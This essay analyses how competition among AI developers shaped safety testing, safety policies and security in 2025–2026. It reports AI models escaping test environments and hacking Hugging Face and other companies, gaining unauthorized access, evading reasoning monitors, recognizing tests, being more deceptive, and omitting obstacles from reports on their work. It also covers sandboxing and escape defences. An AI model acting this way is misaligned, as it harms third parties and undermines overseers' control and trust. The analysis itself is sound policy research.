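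OpenAI's combined update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it early liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, then began restoring the previous version on April 28. It has since promised to block a launch over doubts like those testers', even when trials with users go well.

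OpenAI gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, but there is no evidence that a rival's launch rushed the decision. OpenAI did not mention competitors or a deadline in its account of the episode. Competition may have led OpenAI to give the ratings more weight, because users who like a model are less likely to switch to another company's, but this is an inference. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build the missing test.

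The original release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, is better evidence of a fixed deadline. According to Windows Central, OpenAI planned the launch party before the safety tests were complete. However, pressure from rivals is only one of many reasons a company might choose a particular date.

Google released Gemini 2.5 on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's limits and dangers. It published an incomplete card 22 days later and added the results of its tests for dangerous abilities 12 days after that. On April 2, Google wrote that it evaluates its most advanced models for dangerous abilities "prior to their release", but CNBC found that it later deleted those four words. Google may have tested the model before release and written up the results late, but customers had no way of knowing whether it had.

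### The releases of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed that the race should slow down. Their companies kept releasing products, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic alone launched at least five products in the 75 days from September 3.

| Date | Developer | Event |
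|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Announces that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 7 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

A developer could keep up this pace and still test every model for six months if it tested two or three at once. But each model would be six months old at release. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so by then customers could download an open-weight model that was just as good. A developer that sells access to its models can't wait that long unless its rivals do too.

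With each Astra release, OpenAI published a long report on its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception, of how well the safeguards withstand attempts to break them, and of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research did some of the alignment testing. This list shows what OpenAI tested, but not how much time each team had.

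The results for GPT-6.2 give reason to doubt quick tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a developer learns little by running the same automated tests faster. Testers need more realistic situations, which probably take longer to build.

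Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report, its fullest account of risk, every three to six months rather than with every model. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. At the pace of autumn 2026, it can release several models between two reports.

The time between the end of training and release has also become a less reliable measure of how much testing a model gets. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. The company also requires evidence of good behavior during training, and says these rules slow its releases. Some checking happens after release because, OpenAI argues, no fixed set of tests can anticipate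 everything a model will do. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, but OpenAI planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

### How to tell whether rivals were the cause

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and advertised it with direct comparisons. OpenAI said that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher on a test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested a model in eight days, so Anthropic's launch can have shortened Astra's testing by only a few days, if at all.

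Developers could show whether rival launches shorten testing by publishing four dates for each model: when training ended, when testing began and ended, and when they had originally planned to release it. Researchers could then look for cases in which a rival launched unexpectedly during testing. Suppose a developer plans six weeks of tests for each of ten similar models. Testing takes the full six weeks for the five models that face no rival launch, but only four weeks for the five that do. Automation and smaller changes between models would shorten testing in both groups, so they would not explain the two-week difference.

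Researchers would still have to rule out causes that affect several companies at once, such as the arrival of new chips. Companies also set deadlines for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, holds an annual conference for software developers, which is a natural occasion to present new products.

A rival's delay would also be a useful test, because a developer should then lose less by waiting. After OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic could postpone its next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 six weeks later. Its planned release dates would show whether it had used OpenAI's delay to test for longer.

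The Financial Times' sources named competition as OpenAI's motive, but they were anonymous and may not have known why the company's leaders chose particular dates. Internal messages could provide more direct evidence. In a February 2025 memo seen by CNBC, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He asked for ideas that Google could test quickly and complained that its products had too many filters. The memo links competition to speed and looser filters, but its remarks on testing seem to be about trying out new ideas, not safety checks.

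### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Outsiders can study written promises more easily than testing schedules, because developers publish them. Some promises explicitly depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's framework covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of danger. It can do so only under these conditions:

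- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

Suppose two developers follow this rule and both have safeguards worth 8 out of 10. A third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. If the other conditions hold, the first two may drop to 4. They can't go below 3, and neither can use the other to justify going lower, because their safeguards are equal. The rule therefore prevents developers that obey it from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower theirs.

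The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan cyberattacks, a second such model may add little risk. But a model that might escape from its developer's computers adds a new danger whatever rivals have released. OpenAI also makes the judgment itself, when it has a commercial reason to find the added risk small.

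OpenAI may change or remove the clause. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 approaches the problem from the other side. It sets out when the company has to match its rivals or wait, mainly for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

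- If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its models until it can.
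- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commits Anthropic to wait when the race is close and even one rival has weak safeguards, which is when the race models predict the most danger.

The two policies also have different defaults when information about rivals is missing. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if it has proof that a rival is careless, so without that proof the strict rule stays in force. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has proof that its rivals are behind or careful. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has separate plans that don't depend on rivals, including a promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

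### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made no exception for what competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The pledge also covered releases, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. The new policy contains the conditional promises about competitors, recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone, and public safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding.

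Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

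The company also gave reasons less related to competition. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security it might later need against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible for any company. Competition makes uncertain tests and inadequate security harder to deal with, because a developer that waits for them to improve may fall behind its rivals.

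Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the clearest case in which a frontier developer has named competition as a reason for weakening a safety rule, but it is weaker evidence that competition has changed how developers behave. Anthropic gave up the pledge before it became hard to keep, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which careless developers set the pace, had "not yet arisen". In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it was no longer obliged to.

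Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A board member defended the change by saying that the old rule tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him before they sailed past the Sirens. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be wrong, but Odysseus wanted the ropes because he expected to change his mind under temptation, and a developer in a close race has a similar problem.

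Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argued that they had stalled regulation for years. He said that if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, rivals would have faced the same rules and the race might not have escalated. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union, which partly answers this criticism. But by its own description, those laws require developers to create and publish safety frameworks, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

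Anthropic's conditional promises might still slow a race if developers could check one another's safeguards. Each developer would then have a reason to improve its safeguards, because doing so would help trigger the other's promise to wait. Without such checks, a developer will hold back only if it is willing to do so alone. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5.

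## Security against theft, intrusion and escape

A developer that holds back a model also has to keep outsiders from stealing it and keep the model from escaping. Competition affects this security work differently from safety research, because alignment research mostly requires chips and scarce researchers, while security requires some of both but mainly slows down other work. Engineers wait for permission to open a file, researchers can't connect an experiment to the internet, and new software has to pass a review before anyone can run it.

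Developers also keep more of the benefit from security than from publishing alignment research, which their rivals can use too. Protecting its weights lets a company keep its lead.

### What a thief gains

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) explains that a model's weights contain the results of all the developer's spending on data, research and compute. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training has become far more expensive since then, so stealing the weights now saves a thief much more money.

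If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses part of its lead. The public is also at risk, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring and use it for cyberattacks or weapons. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that developers should already be able to keep out criminals, because criminals might publish the weights, and nobody could then recall them.

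Suppose better security would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 5 percent, and a theft would cost the developer $6 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The improvement is worth $300 million a year to the developer (5 percent of $6 billion) and $1 billion a year to everyone else. If it costs $500 million a year, including the cost of delays, the developer has no commercial reason to pay for it, even though the total benefit is $1.3 billion a year.

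Closer competition raises both the value and the cost of better security. If customers switch so quickly that losing the lead would cost the developer $12 billion, better security is worth $600 million to it, so it spends the $500 million required. But delays also cost more when rivals are close. If they raise the cost of security from $500 million to $900 million, the developer again decides not to buy it.

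Short leads also make a released model less worth stealing. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a thief gains only that much time over someone who waits and downloads a similar model legally. OpenAI similarly wrote in April 2026 that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt.

A thief would gain more from unreleased models than from released ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, argues that developers should strengthen security for unreleased models first. These are probably the most capable models, some have no safeguards, and outsiders rarely examine them.

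### A theft adds a competitor

In the Cournot example with three firms, each has 325 left for safety after paying 300 to stay at the frontier. If a thief enters as a fourth seller, each of the three has 100 left. The thief also earns 400 from sales but doesn't pay the 300, so it has four times as much left as each of the others.

A thief would struggle to sell a stolen model openly and would need many chips to run it for many customers. A government, or a developer under its protection, could instead use the model privately, which would take few customers from the victim but could still make the race closer. In Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race, when every team's ability is public, the leader can choose safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8, and if a theft halves the lead, safety falls to 0.4. A leader that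 only suspects a theft may also reduce safety.

Stolen weights give a thief only one generation of a model. To build the next, the thief needs the developer's research methods, which are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation or learn them by glancing at a screen.

A model that can do AI research would reduce this difficulty, because the thief could use it to develop its successor. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list a developer close to fully automating its research among the main cases that need the strongest security. They expect such a developer's models to be worth more for internal research than for sales to customers.

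Developers have a weaker commercial reason to prevent a model from escaping than to prevent its theft, because an escape gives no rival a lead. They still risk lawsuits and lost customers, but much of the harm may fall on others. Thiergart and colleagues find that protections against state hackers overlap substantially with those against a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. A developer that worries only about theft will therefore also pay for some protection against escape.

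### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, login with more than a password |
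| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept on servers and off personal devices, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights, and only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
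| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Customers and insurers expect any serious technology company to have most of the protections in the first two levels, and modern cloud services include some of them. Work becomes less convenient at SL3, because researchers who used to open the weights directly now have to use software that allows only certain operations. RAND warns that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping systems running. For example, if an important machine fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault.

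Some security measures, such as the limit on outgoing data, can slow researchers as well as thieves. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the building's outgoing connection is limited to 1 megabyte a second. A thief would need 23 days to send out a full copy, which gives the company time to notice, but the company would need just as long to send a new version to another of its own data centers.

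Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers use encrypted disks for large data transfers. Their draft standard would keep a model's weights in systems that each sit inside a single building and have no outside network connections. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. One speculative alternative is for the sites to exchange these updates by disk once a day. The rule would have little effect on a developer with all its chips in one place, but a developer that rents chips in many places might have to reorganize its training.

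The rules would slow some safety research too. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings and need direct access to its weights. Under the draft standard, they would work inside the sealed-off systems, where all code must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. A researcher who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon might manage only one or two, so strong security can reduce a safety team's output even if its budget stays the same.

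The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people are allowed to access them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some thought developers could impose these limits without hindering legitimate work, while others thought the limits would severely harm that work and stop few thieves. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were the most controversial, so a developer in a hurry can find respected experts who support the less disruptive choice.

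RAND judged that SL5 was not possible for anyone in 2024, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A task force that includes Thiergart and colleagues wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse the result. Buildings and chips with the right protections take years to design, so developers would have to start paying for them long before knowing whether they need them. A company that expects to lose its lead within months has little commercial reason to do that.

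### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier developers at roughly SL3. Anthropic has gone further in places. It runs only approved programs on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, and it limits outgoing data, though through its network rather than the special hardware that SL4 calls for. There is less public information about OpenAI. The essay's rating is one analyst's judgment, not the result of an inspection, so it could be too high or too low for a particular company.

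Several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 suggest a general rating can hide weak spots. In March, the company accidentally revealed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview and exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, according to the same essay, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. None of these lapses is known to have exposed model weights.

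Like Anthropic, OpenAI appears to have had a security lapse. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

A developer may protect its weights much better than its office systems, which would be a sensible priority. But internal messages can contain research methods that help a rival, and RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another.

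The same measures may also protect less as AI improves. RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If a criminal group with such a model can do what only a state could do in 2024, SL3 measures may no longer keep that group out. Developers would have to keep spending more on security to stay at the same level.

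According to the essay, companies have powerful incentives to do little more than they do now, and there is no sign that the American government will force them to do more. The essay also advises companies to ask their staff how stricter security would affect their work. Rivals are already bidding for the same researchers, some of whom may prefer an employer that lets them work from home with full access to the models. A developer that tightens security when its rivals do not therefore risks losing staff as well as time.

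### Anthropic's rule change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it would soon apply for the first time. The standard was meant to protect models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The previous version already did not require protection against the most capable state hackers. The new version also stopped requiring protection against employees who had access to the systems that process model weights, or who could request it temporarily. Anthropic still had to guard against other employees and most criminal hackers.

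Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect. After the change, the company's standard required less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop disloyal employees as well as criminal groups.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have changed the rule to fit the release. Without the change, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its own policy if its protections did not meet the old wording. Google had released Gemini 2.5 in March and OpenAI had released o3 in April, so a delay would have been expensive. But companies also check a standard's wording most carefully just before they have to comply with it, and Anthropic may have decided that it had promised more than any developer could deliver. Many of RAND's experts considered insiders a serious danger and disagreed about how far to restrict their access.

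No public evidence shows that a rival's release caused the change. Anthropic could have made its motives clearer by publishing an assessment of its security against the old standard. In 2026, Anthropic linked competition and security more explicitly. GovAI cites a RAND security level as an example of a measure in Anthropic's old policy that the company thinks makes sense only if other developers match it.

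### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped their test environment and moved through other parts of OpenAI's research systems to reach Hugging Face.

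Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Still, another company had to detect and stop the attack, a clear example of an externality. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and asked the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior.

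OpenAI said in August that before the incident it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. This saved some compute and engineering time.

It first stopped frontier models from running in its research computing clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. Engineers then examined each research job to decide whether it could resume, and some jobs needed changes first.

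OpenAI also separated risky jobs from one another and from the internet, removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and cut back permanent permissions for people and programs. Its strictest rules applied to Astra, although OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack. While many Astra jobs waited, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first to try to protect that research from delays caused by the new security rules.

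Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI did not quantify these delays. As a hypothetical example, a developer that puts 30 percent of its research jobs on hold for five weeks loses as much research time as if it had stopped all of them for a week and a half.

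OpenAI also moved staff to security. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in early September, Brockman said, "we actually took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves". He did not say how many people this was or how long they would stay. Production engineers normally keep a company's products running, so the move probably took more from product work than from research. The engineers also used Astra to search for weaknesses in the company's systems and help repair them, which made each engineer more productive than a security engineer would have been a year earlier.

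OpenAI did more than make an emergency repair. By November, it was training its frontier models without live internet access and had disconnected entire computing clusters from outside networks. It also directed teams of its strongest models to try to break out, so that it could find weaknesses before other models did.

### Why OpenAI did not do this earlier

Brockman attributes the incident to OpenAI misjudging the risk. In an August blog post, he wrote that it "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Companies can make this kind of mistake without pressure from rivals. RAND's examples of severe breaches include some at American intelligence agencies, which had invested heavily in security and did not compete for customers.

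The interviewer from Stratechery pressed Brockman on why OpenAI had not secured its systems before. Brockman said the tests had been running in a closed-off environment that turned out to be inadequate. He said some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a much stronger one early in 2026 because they expected models to become good at hacking, but he did not say whether the July tests had used it. He also said that OpenAI could perhaps have started its big security effort a couple of months earlier, but would have made much less progress with the weaker models it had then.

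This last argument has some force, since an AI that finds more flaws makes each hour of security work more valuable. But OpenAI did not need Astra to check whether a test environment could reach the internet. It also knew that its models could become dangerous to others, yet it underestimated the danger from its own tests. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could pose a "high" risk, and was strengthening its models for defensive security work. In February 2026, OpenAI started a program to give trusted defenders access to its models' hacking skills.

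The evidence that competition played a part is circumstantial. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a source as saying that Brockman was building a leadership team he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. A company with those aims has good reasons to keep its engineers on products. Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI also assigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, so it already had the people but had given them other work. But none of this shows that anyone at OpenAI proposed better isolation in the spring and was turned down in order to meet a release date.

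At the end of July, OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other teams. The Next Web noted that the order of events doesn't prove a connection. The team still existed when the models escaped, so disbanding it can't explain the incident, though it could make another misjudgment more or less likely.

Competition and misjudgment can also combine to delay security work. Suppose a security program costs $200 million and would prevent a breach costing the developer $2 billion. The program pays for itself if the chance of a breach is above 10 percent. If close rivals make the delays it causes more expensive, raising its cost to $400 million, the chance must be above 20 percent. A developer that wrongly puts the chance at 5 percent won't adopt the program in either case, so misjudgment alone explains its inaction. One that puts the chance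 at 15 percent would have adopted the program without close rivals, so competition explains its inaction.

OpenAI's behavior after July fits the first case slightly better. Its rivals did not slow down with it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted its decision with Meta's acceleration that August. OpenAI paid for security anyway once it had seen what its models could do. But the incident also made another breach more damaging, since a second one before the stock-market listing could have driven away investors and customers. OpenAI might therefore have acted in August even if competition had held it back in the spring.

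To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how likely OpenAI thought a breach was before July, and whether its managers turned down security work to save time. They could learn this from internal planning documents but not from reviews of how the models behaved, although a company in a hurry may never have estimated the likelihood of a breach.

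## Why developers spent more on safety in 2026 despite their rivals

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up time, chips or researchers for safety on their own, although Amodei estimated that American frontier developers were rarely more than a few months apart. Under the simplest version of the argument about competition, a developer with such close rivals wouldn't do this.

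### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed development of Astra partly because of a safety framework it already had. On August 7, it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Using the clause about careless rivals would have required a public announcement, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried to use it.

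When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was using smaller runs to check how its models behaved and to gather evidence that they were aligned, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Indian Express's *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns* quoted Glaese as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

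The pause had little effect on OpenAI's immediate product plans. Constantin reported that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra went on sale 16 days after the announcement.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

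OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. Its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 during that wait.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). That is nearly 3 percent of its roughly 5,300 employees. The company also assigned pretraining researchers to security work, and its product teams temporarily stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

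On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. It then paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of those models.

In public, Anthropic sounded less worried. In mid-August it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It disclosed its partial pause only on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The argument and the pause are compatible because Anthropic never stopped all its training. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have wrongly concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down.

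On November 30, Amodei announced further steps:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
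- A new model that advances the frontier can't help with research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).
- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

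Of these measures, the training delay probably sets Anthropic back the most. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. The 14-day wait sets it back much less. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, researchers without it make 14 days of progress in two weeks instead of 16.8, so Anthropic loses less than three days with each such model. The release pause may also set Anthropic back only a little at first, because Fable 5.2 was just three weeks old when Amodei announced the pause.

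The 100 or more people now moving to safety work would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff, if Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 is right. Many of them had been working to make models more capable, so their moves also slow that research.

Anthropic could reverse all of these steps. Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

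### What other developers did

Google and Meta had similar accidents. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. KTVU reported that Google disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal asked about the attacks. In August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have paused training. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, the last on November 18, and PYMNTS described Meta as accelerating.

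Anthropic had also suggested to investors that it would not slow down by itself. Mowshowitz read its October prospectus as saying that it would accept outside evaluators but take the other steps only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus understated how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and the delay suggests he was right.

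### Fear after the summer's incidents

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible hacking ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also cited the attack, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

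Li Gan's model of AI races shows how fear can lead a developer to delay even when competition is as strong as before. With three developers, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Suppose that in June a developer's managers think a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 0.05, so they keep going. If the July incidents convince them that the reduction would be 0.10, they wait, even though their rivals are no further behind.

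Fear can't be the whole explanation, though it fits the events of August well. Google and Meta had incidents too. Anthropic began moving engineers in April, before the July disclosures, though its leak in March and the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April may have been enough to worry it. Amodei also said that no actual or suspected security incident had prompted the November delay. The summer's events may still have influenced him, since he had cited them in September as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

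### What customers and employees want

Unreliable models may also be hard to sell. Albergotti (2026) argues in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that "safety is the product" for AI companies, and that OpenAI wouldn't last long if its products were unreliable.

A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want one that ignores the limits of its task, which explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra quite well.

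Customer demand is a weaker explanation for the training pauses, because customers couldn't yet buy the models involved. OpenAI itself also paid for the extra monitoring of its internal research. Customers benefit from such work only if it makes later products more reliable or prevents an accident that affects them.

Customers also showed little sign of punishing OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, that people disliked several of Anthropic's models, and that Astra was impressive. This is weak evidence that many customers choose models mainly by ability, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter.

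Sales data could better test whether customers care about this kind of safety. If they do, the customers whose agents can reach sensitive systems should have cut their spending most after each disclosure.

Competition for employees may have helped safety more than competition for customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Amodei has an interest in telling this story and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that some candidates may praise a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

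In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and that some people in the industry thought it led directly to the training pauses. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, so staff pressure was not enough to produce a pause everywhere. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter partly expressed what leaders already wanted.

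### Money and a lead

OpenAI announced a pause in August although its finances were weaker than those of Anthropic, which argued that it didn't need one. This suggests that a strong financial position wasn't what made restraint possible. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit on revenue of more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion, and its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some of OpenAI's shareholders were also unhappy that it hadn't made more progress in catching up with Anthropic.

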